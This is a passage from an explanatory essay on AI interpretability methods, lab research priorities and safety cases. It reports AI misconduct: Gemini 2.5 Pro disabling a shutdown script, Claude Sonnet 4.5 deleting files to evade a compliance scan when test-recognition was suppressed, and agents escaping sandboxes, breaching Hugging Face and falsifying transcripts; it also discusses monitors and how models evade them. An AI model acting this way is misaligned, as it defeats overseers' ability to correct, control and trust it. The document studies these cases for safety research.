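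More systematic tests also gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the model and in the simplified version behind the graph, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on this measure, so behavioural faithfulness had improved without a matching improvement in explanatory faithfulness.

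Holding attention fixed also hides some mechanisms completely. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it outputs "B" because it attends to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of its interpretability research, lists a method from July 2025 that explains attention through features and adds the result to the graphs. Fixed attention was therefore a limitation of the method's first version, not of every possible graph.

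### Models trained to be simple inside

Researchers can train a model that is simpler to describe, instead of looking for a simpler description of an existing model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). At each training step they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

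They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model needed those parts.

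In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

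Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a simple one, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the full model made the predicted error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation is therefore fruitful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

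A circuit of this kind consists of the model's own parts rather than a stand-in that might work differently, but its scope is still narrow. The quotation circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four central components and the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter for other text. Gao and colleagues also found that only some of the nodes had a single meaning throughout the training data.

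The main drawback is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. With current techniques, performance and interpretability do conflict in language models, although Rudin called such a conflict a myth.

The conflict also depends on the size of the model. When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero without enlarging the model, the circuits became smaller and the predictions got worse. When they widened the model but kept the number of nonzero weights constant, both the circuits and the predictions improved. They have not yet been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the models interpretable. They expect these sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

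Later work has looked at parts as small as individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in a sparse model can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker for a second feature. Used this way, the sparse model is again a stand-in, and researchers have to check whether it works like the original.

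### Activation oracles

Anyone who uses a dictionary, graph or circuit still has to interpret it, a point that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes about such tools. An explanation in ordinary language would be easier to read, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model, but its answer may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

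Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations instead. They inserted activations from the model under study into the oracle, a specially trained copy of that model, and asked it questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in many the oracle had to predict the words before or after a given point.

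To test the oracles, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. For one of the three kinds of secret they tested, however, prompting the model worked better than the oracle. They acknowledge that they give up mechanistic understanding for a simple interface. The oracle gives no reasons for its answer, and it often answers even when its confidence is low.

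An oracle can also give a correct answer without detecting anything beyond the text. If it can reconstruct nearby words from the activations, it can guess the rest as any reader might. To rule this out, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the length of a swimming pool. They found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions, so the words were identical but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and never correctly identified the missing information.

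In another of their tests, 49% of the oracle's answers were vague or generic. But when the researchers slightly altered a model's activations to make it talk like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and gave the oracle activations from several layers. With the same amount of training, its score on a benchmark adjusted for guessing rose from 0.244 to 0.435. More specific training questions made the answers less vague but at first increased the number of false details. Further changes reduced these, although the improved oracles still hallucinate often.

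Bauer and colleagues also show how to trade scope for faithfulness. On a secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked it ten times per item and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. For 1,000 items, a user would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong.

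An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. In *When activation oracles learn not to read* (2026), oracles failed to report particular concepts that a simple method could still find in the activations, and the failing oracles were usually confident.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle depends on the questions people ask. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needs no question. It has two parts, both language models. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction, measured as:

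fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. These scores show that the text contains a lot of information about the activation, but not that the text's statements are true, because two models could in principle communicate through text that means something different to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the explanations in other ways.

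| What they wanted to know | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text include information that the activation should contain? | Five tasks with known answers | Scores improved during training, though one rose only from 83% to 86% |
| Does it contain a private code? | Paraphrase it, reorder it or translate it into French | Reconstruction became only slightly worse |
| Does it describe something that affects the output? | Edit the text, turn it back into an activation and use the difference to alter the model | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme in a poem about half the time |
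| Does it agree with another method? | Compare it with dictionary features | Strong agreement, but the text often made more specific claims |
| Are its checkable claims true? | Compare them with the text the model was processing | Many were false, and the rate stayed about the same during training |

The false claims are mostly wrong about details. For example, one explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, so readers can reduce errors by accepting less precision. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are also more reliable.

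Nobody can directly check a claim such as "the model suspects that this is a test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims indirectly, by making test prompts more realistic, which should reduce any suspicion. Across eleven sets of tests, mentions of testing in the explanations either became less common or stayed the same. They conclude that the explanations can be used to detect changes in this suspicion, but not to measure its strength.

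In one case, outside evidence supported an explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts in English. The explanations suggested that it had been treating the user as a Russian speaker from early in the conversation. The researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

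These explanations describe what an activation contains at one point in one layer, but not how the model calculated it. The model that writes the explanations may also infer things the activation doesn't contain. Covering a long conversation takes a lot of computation because each activation needs about 500 tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

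### How the four methods compare

| Method | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Scope | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionaries | Errors of 11.5% and 21.7% in the largest versions | About 90 to 235 features per token | Any text, but worse on unusual text; contents without steps | Exact numbers with rough labels |
| Attribution graphs | Often right about nearby effects, less so over many layers | Tens to hundreds of nodes | One prompt at a time, with useful results for about a quarter | Exact contributions, but broad groups of features |
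| Weight-sparse models | High on the tasks tested | As few as 4 connections | Simple tasks in small, specially trained models | High enough to predict particular errors |
| Oracles and language autoencoders | Many false details | Ordinary sentences | Almost any activation, if the user can afford it; contents without steps | Often either vague or specific and unreliable |

No method is best in every column, but the table doesn't establish a general tradeoff, because the methods explain different models and researchers measured them differently. Comparisons within each method are more informative.

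With a given method and a fixed budget, researchers can usually gain one quality by giving up another, for example by raising λ, removing more nodes from a graph, setting more weights to zero or requiring more agreement between an oracle's answers. But better versions have improved several qualities at once. Larger dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku were more faithful and used fewer features per token, wider sparse models had smaller circuits and made better predictions, and retrained oracles became less vague and more accurate. These joint improvements rule out an increase tradeoff between the qualities. There could still be a Levins tradeoff, since none of the methods has reached the maximum of every quality.

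Larger dictionaries did not match the model's mechanisms better, and further training did not make the autoencoders' claims more truthful. Suzuki and Wang's theorem implies that a complete explanation of a model with much memorised knowledge must be long, but nobody has traced either problem to that limit. The evidence so far fits a frontier that better methods keep moving, but it can't show how far it will move.

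### Whether models reuse their mechanisms

How much faithfulness or simplicity a broad explanation loses depends partly on the model. If a model handles many inputs with the same mechanism, one explanation can cover them all, just as one value for mass covers every electron.

Lindsey and colleagues found several examples of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual in these graphs, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.

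They then compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different alphabets. If this pattern continues, the mechanisms of more capable models could be more uniform across languages, but two models are little evidence of a trend.

The model also reuses its arithmetic in different contexts. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in astronomical tables, accounts and academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers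 ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Reuse has made at least one broader explanation possible. Ameisen and colleagues studied the connections between features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and could interpret most of them. The same approach was much less successful for the model as a whole. It produced many strong connections that have no effect in practice, because the features they link are never active together.

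Even a shared feature may explain only part of what happens on each prompt. Only 10 of the 27 multilingual features were influential enough to appear in the simplified graphs for all three languages. In the arithmetic examples, the model must detect that a table or a reference calls for addition before it can use the shared feature, and Lindsey and colleagues have not explained how it does this in each case.

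Suppose a model does 100 tasks, each with a ten-step mechanism, and six of the steps are the same for every task. Explaining each task separately takes 1,000 steps. Explaining the shared steps only once reduces the total to 6 + 100 × 4 = 406, but every additional task still adds four steps.

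## 2025 and 2026: laboratories turn from complete explanations to partial ones

For several years, leading interpretability teams hoped to explain whole models, which they called reverse engineering, by analogy with recovering a program's source code from the finished program. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) set out the aspirations of Anthropic's researchers. They first had to deal with superposition, the overlap of many concepts in the same neurons, and then make their methods work on large models. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made the case for such research.

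By December 2026, the interpretability teams at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had given priority to narrower explanations.

### Google DeepMind's change of aim

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Wiblin interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2025 and reported his view that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from complete reverse engineering to problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer. For each problem, they look for a "proxy task", a related task on which they can measure success with today's models. In one task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it.

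The team's experience with sparse dictionaries explains much of the change. They worked on dictionaries for much of 2024 and judged progress by the reconstruction error at a given number of active features. Better designs improved this tradeoff between faithfulness and simplicity. But Nanda and colleagues could not tell how much a lower error mattered, because nobody knew how low it had to be for a dictionary to be useful for a particular purpose. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few dictionary features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, and this mostly turned out to be false. Dictionaries were more useful for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a given person or place.

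Nanda and colleagues also list obstacles to a complete explanation. The error in dictionaries shows no sign of disappearing. Networks often compensate when a researcher disables a component, as GPT-2 small's backup heads did, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the component does. Models now use tools and work through long exchanges, which makes the process to be explained much more complicated. Models trained to be simple inside are still too expensive to compete with the best ordinary ones.

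These obstacles don't prove that a complete explanation is impossible, and the team says that more time and investment might overcome them. Its claim is about where an additional researcher would do the most good. The change of aim is therefore good evidence that complete explanations take a lot of time and resources with current methods, but much weaker evidence of a permanent limit.

Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. They describe an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated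 in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. This explanation is short and covers only one aspect of behaviour in one setting, but the researchers could test a prediction based on it.

### Anthropic's change of aim

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studies that describe models at several levels of abstraction. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving practical.

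Lindsey's other reasons concern what recent models do. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Models can also now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

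Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey warns that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The warning is well founded, because natural language autoencoders, one such tool, produce many false details.

The two laboratories differ over how to do the research. Lindsey told Nanda and colleagues that measurable tasks are useful for checking a result at the end but don't help much along the way. Lindsey's team usually picks a puzzling behaviour and experiments freely until it finds a cause.

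### The case for a complete explanation

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, still defends the aim of complete explanation, though not on OpenAI's behalf. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares partial methods to looking for a fault in a program by printing out a few values at a time, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Complete understanding is more like using a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who don't understand why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working, and future models may differ greatly from current ones.

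Gao points to measurable progress. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. The circuits in weight-sparse models explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these smaller circuits come from models trained to be simple, so the comparison does not show that ordinary models have become easier to explain. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness. He takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to measure progress, but it also suggests that the field has far to go. He accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

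One reply to Gao argues that it is. AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. A person could look up only what is relevant to one question, but would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. This objection matters for safety because even a narrow explanation can depend on a claim about the whole model. It is weaker if the question is limited to certain inputs and the claim needs to hold only for those.

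Another reply to Gao defends complete explanations because partial ones may not last. If developers train a model until a monitor no longer detects a problem, the model may learn to hide the problem from the monitor. Developers who understood the problem's cause could correct it directly.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that a team cannot pursue understanding and measurable results together. It argues that methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources, and on practical tasks they compete with methods that need fewer and don't look inside. Teams will keep whichever methods perform best on the task, whether or not they explain anything. Nanda and colleagues partly concede this. They say that Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the project they most often cite as a success, was an application and not a contribution to understanding.

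### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a September 2025 report on how the company tested the model, includes a test with 100 invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The previous version, Claude Sonnet 4, took a harmful or dishonest action in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but over 80% of its answers included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. The results therefore don't show whether it behaves as well in real use or only when it recognises a test.

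Anthropic looked for evidence of this recognition inside the model. Some dictionary features had become more active on such scenarios during the later stages of training, including features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that these features were also active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

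The researchers also compared the scores that the two versions gave to each possible next token, and exaggerated the difference. In effect, they used:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α to 0 gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to −1 gives Claude Sonnet 4. In one scenario, a company was considering splitting up the AI's monitoring system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed the costs and risks without mentioning a test. With α at 1, the model began by saying that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it into manipulating information. The scores for the ordinary answer contained a trace of this suspicion, although the text showed no sign of it.

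To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic tried to suppress it. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent recognition. Ten were dictionary features, such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One was the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". In each run of the test scenarios, the researchers pushed the model's activations at every token away from one of the 14 directions.

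| Scenarios | Answers that remarked on a test, before suppression | Misaligned actions before suppression | Misaligned actions during suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chances for misconduct | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made remarks about testing less common. Suppressing ten random dictionary features reduced the remarks by less and caused no misconduct, so disturbing the model was not enough to make it misbehave. This comparison is fairer for the dictionary features than for the prompt pairs, because the researchers suppressed the random features at the same strength as the other dictionary features but scaled the prompt pairs separately.

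In one scenario, the model works for a company that has shared confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete them. When the researchers suppressed the difference between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation with a user", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

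Anthropic also tried suppression in longer conversations, in which another AI model played the user and looked for bad behaviour. Suppressing any of several directions made such behaviour more common, and the strongest effects were much larger than those from suppressing random features. When "fake or suspicious content" was suppressed, the model trained a system on private data marked "do not use", while stating that this broke the rules. In most of the new misconduct, the model went along with harmful instructions or circumstances, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

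### What the suppression experiment could not show

Nanda and colleagues say the experiment revealed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8%, which goes beyond the evidence. The figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions on one of three sets of scenarios, and most directions gave between 0 and 5%. It doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. That rate could be higher if some recognition survived the suppression, or lower if the interference impaired the model's reasoning. Anthropic raised the possibility of impaired reasoning in the case of the deleted files, because the model didn't discuss the deletion, whereas it usually discusses its misbehavior when there is no interference.

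The experiment also leaves the mechanism uncertain. A direction might combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, so that suppressing it weakens both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the prompt pairs contain nothing about right and wrong, but could not rule it out. It also could not tell whether the model's internal recognition of a test prevents misconduct or whether its written remarks about the test do.

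Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. An earlier version from the same training run misbehaved more when this recognition was suppressed, in some cases more than Claude Sonnet 4. The final version never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, so training had probably improved its behaviour in other ways. Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, agrees that recognition is not the main reason for the better scores. Behaviour also improved in parts of the assessment where the model had too little context to tell a test from ordinary use.

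This explanation is very incomplete. It identifies directions that affect behaviour but does not show how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its decision. Nanda and colleagues say that partial understanding "sufficed", and it was enough to show that the perfect score could not be taken at face value. A better estimate of the model's behaviour in real use would have required a more complete explanation or more realistic tests.

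### Internal evidence in later system cards

Anthropic has continued to use evidence from inside its models to investigate doubts about behavioural tests. In late 2025, it again suppressed a model's recognition that it was being tested, this time in Claude Opus 4.5, and examined which features were active when the model left out important information. The system card also reports an "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents the two in similar ways, an active deception feature is weak evidence that it is deceiving anyone.

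The 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 contains a similar finding. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that it remarks on tests much more often than earlier models. So far the effects on behaviour have been modest. The internal finding alone could not show this, because a model may represent a difference without acting on it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Its card includes analyses of the model's internals alongside tests of its ability to evade safeguards, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card.

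A developer may decide not to rely on tests that a model can recognise too easily. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often remarked that these were tests, and Anthropic expected it to recognise them even when it did not say so.

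In these examples, internal evidence helps readers interpret a behavioural result, but researchers do not argue that a model is safe because they understand its mechanism.

### What it means to find nothing

Some researchers had hoped for more from internal evidence. A deceptive AI system could output whatever its developers wanted to hear, but faking its internal processes would presumably be harder. Nanda once accepted this as a reason to expect highly reliable safeguards from interpretability. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he changed his mind. Existing tools miss things, and researchers can't measure how much because they have no independent record of what a model is computing. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules, and a capable model might learn to make its internal processes harder to read.

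Nanda is more hopeful that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but says that "failure to do so tells us little". Suppose, for example, that 10% of models have a harmful hidden goal, and that a tool flags 30% of those models and 1% of the others. If the tool flags a model, the probability that it has a hidden goal rises from 10% to about 77%. If the tool doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to about 7%. With a tool that caught 99% of hidden goals, the probability for an unflagged model would fall to about 0.1%.

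Finding nothing can therefore be strong evidence, but only if the tool rarely misses, and nobody knows how often current tools miss things in real models. Researchers can estimate the miss rate with planted goals, as in the proxy task described earlier, but goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

The financial scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are an example of this problem. Suppression caused no misconduct there, and Anthropic counted this among the signs that the model is fairly well aligned. The model rarely remarked on testing in these scenarios. Its good behaviour was probably genuine if it seldom recognised them as tests, but the result is only weak evidence of alignment if it recognised them silently and the chosen directions missed this.

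One reply to Nanda proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model that they try to explain. Nanda added that the exact strengths of dictionary features could carry information that nobody understands, and that many rules that each make sense could have unexpected effects together. He thought the idea could help if researchers solved these problems, but doubted that it was practical.

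Another reply is that companies train their models heavily to sound friendly, so what a commercial model says about itself may be less trustworthy than what models in academic experiments say. Its internals could then be better evidence, even if they are hard to read. Nanda's argument allows for this, since he recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, and a method that often misses problems is still useful if it catches some that the others don't.

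Another safeguard is to read the reasoning that a model writes while it works, which Nanda considered an easier place to start than interpretability. This safeguard may be becoming less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

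Investigators of a security breach in July 2026 had little to examine except the AI agents' visible reasoning. The agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that OpenAI said its usual monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but the monitor was not running. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any evidence from inside the model, and METR could not run the main model involved to ask it questions.

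## Whether a safety case can rest on many narrow explanations

So far, laboratories have used evidence from inside their models mainly to interpret test results. To use it to argue that a model is safe, they would have to include partial explanations in a safety case and show that the explanations together support its conclusion.

### How a safety case divides its main claim

A safety case breaks a main claim about a system "in a given operational context" (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*) into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. In an example by Feakins and colleagues, the main claim is that an AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. They divide it by hazard into deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard,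 they set out controls during development, at release and afterwards, and attach data or test results to each control.

Suppose a hospital wants patients to ask a chatbot about their medicines. The main claim of the safety case might be that the chatbot does not recommend a dangerous dose when patients use it in English through the hospital's website.

| Smaller claim | Ordinary evidence | What an explanation could add |
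|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recognises questions about doses | Tests on past questions | A reason to expect that it will recognise unfamiliar wordings |
| It takes its figures from the hospital's database | Comparison of its answers with the database | Evidence that the figures do not come from the model's memory |
| The website blocks other languages | Tests of the filter | Nothing, because the filter is separate software |
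| Staff correct dangerous answers in time | Records from a trial | Nothing |

The safety case's main claim begins with the operating conditions. Without them, the case would have to cover every language and every kind of user. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* distinguishes claims that assert safety outright from claims that hold only under stated constraints. A narrow explanation can support a constrained claim much more easily than an outright one.

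Published proposals for AI also mix claims about the model with claims about its surroundings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI agent trained through debate, a game in which AI systems argue before a judge. Its four main claims are that the agent has become good at the game, that skill at the game implies it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. Evidence from inside the agent could support the claims about honesty but not the one about the setting. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first makes a claim about what to expect given earlier models and training incentives, then adds one about tests of the model itself.

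### What regulators ask developers to show

Laws and official guidance mostly accept test results and documents as evidence of safety. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, and argue that many presume evidence that tests cannot supply, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, expects human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but sets no standard of faithfulness and names no method of checking. California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would have required outside parties to assess safety. Its successor, SB-53, also addresses catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure and incident reports.

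Seth and Sankarapu's conclusions depend partly on their judgement of what outsiders can verify, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text. They also accept that a developer may comply with a law even if no outsider could verify the underlying claim.

They point out that tests can establish that a model has an ability, or that its bias stays within a limit on a given set of cases, but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that concealed one during testing would produce the same test results as a model without one. Explanations of the model's internals could therefore help most with claims that something is absent, which are also the hardest claims for a narrow explanation to support.

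### The argument for a patchwork

The hospital's claim concerns one aspect of the chatbot's behaviour, so an explanation that supports it can ignore how the chatbot forms sentences, chooses a greeting or recalls the capital of France. In the earlier example of a million poems, asking only whether the system refused each prompt made a complete explanation 5,000 times shorter. Most of a model may therefore go unexplained without weakening the safety case, as long as the unexplained part does not affect the behaviour the claim covers.

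Much of science also works with partial models. In *The Dappled World* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes the laws of nature as a patchwork, each holding only where conditions suit it. Her example, borrowed from the philosopher Otto Neurath, is a banknote that the wind blows about a square in Vienna. Physicists can predict how a compact weight will fall, but they have no model in mechanics for where the banknote will land. Cartwright thinks regular behaviour mostly comes from stable arrangements with some protection from interference, such as a well-built machine. Operating conditions can give an AI system some of this protection.

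In *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003), Sandra Mitchell discusses models of how bees and ants divide their work. In one model, the insects inherit different thresholds for responding to a task. In another, they learn from experience, and in a third, they take whatever work they find nearby. Each model describes what would happen if one cause operated alone. Several causes may operate in a real colony, so Mitchell argues that biologists have to combine the models to explain a particular case.

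Cartwright and Mitchell give good reasons not to reject an explanation merely because it is partial. But a safety case needs broader coverage than most sciences do. Physicists lose little if they can't model a banknote blowing in the wind, but a hospital is responsible for every answer its chatbot gives.

A patchwork also lets people divide the work of understanding. Nobody may be able to hold forty explanations in mind, but forty specialists could each check one, so each person's part is simple even if the whole collection is not. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) allow the person who approves a system to rely on other people's understanding, provided the approver grasps what each part contributes to the case and has stated reasons to trust those who checked it.

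### Agreement between independent methods

Independent methods can catch unsafe models that the others miss. If three methods each miss 10% of unsafe models and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of unsafe models will get past all three.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial on this principle. A developer might claim, for example, that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would supply the usual refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence:

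- a probe, which is a simple formula that reads the model's activations and predicts whether a prompt asks for such help
- an experiment that finds components whose removal makes the model stop refusing
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training and not before

An outside body would set minimum standards in advance. For example, the probe would have to score at least 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A verifier would repeat each analysis on hardware that keeps the weights secret, and publish the outcome whether or not the results held up. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set of tests is not yet practical for the largest models.

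### Levins's three relations

Levins wrote that understanding comes from "a relation between the general and the particular". His three relations between models also show how narrow explanations can fit together.

| Relation | Example from the hospital's chatbot | Contribution to the case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A probe and a dictionary feature that both detect questions about doses | Each checks the other | Both may fail on the same questions |
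| Complements | Separate explanations for tablets, injections and children's medicines | Together they cover more questions | Some questions may fall between them |
| Nested | One explanation describes what the chatbot does when a "dose question" signal is active, and another describes what activates the signal | One supplies a term that the other takes for granted | Errors add up along the chain |

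These relations are not interchangeable. Ten explanations of tablet questions may make the hospital more confident about tablets, but they provide no evidence about injections. If the explanations complement each other instead, they may cover ten kinds of question, with no second explanation to check any of them against. This is a practical version of Goldsby's objection that a tradeoff between generality and precision cannot by itself justify every use of multiple models.

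Nested explanations have to hold over the same range of inputs. If two explanations are each right for 99% of questions, they are only guaranteed to both be right for 98%. If the explanation of the signal holds only for questions about tablets, the combined explanation is also limited to those questions.

### Forty explanations and the uncovered fifth

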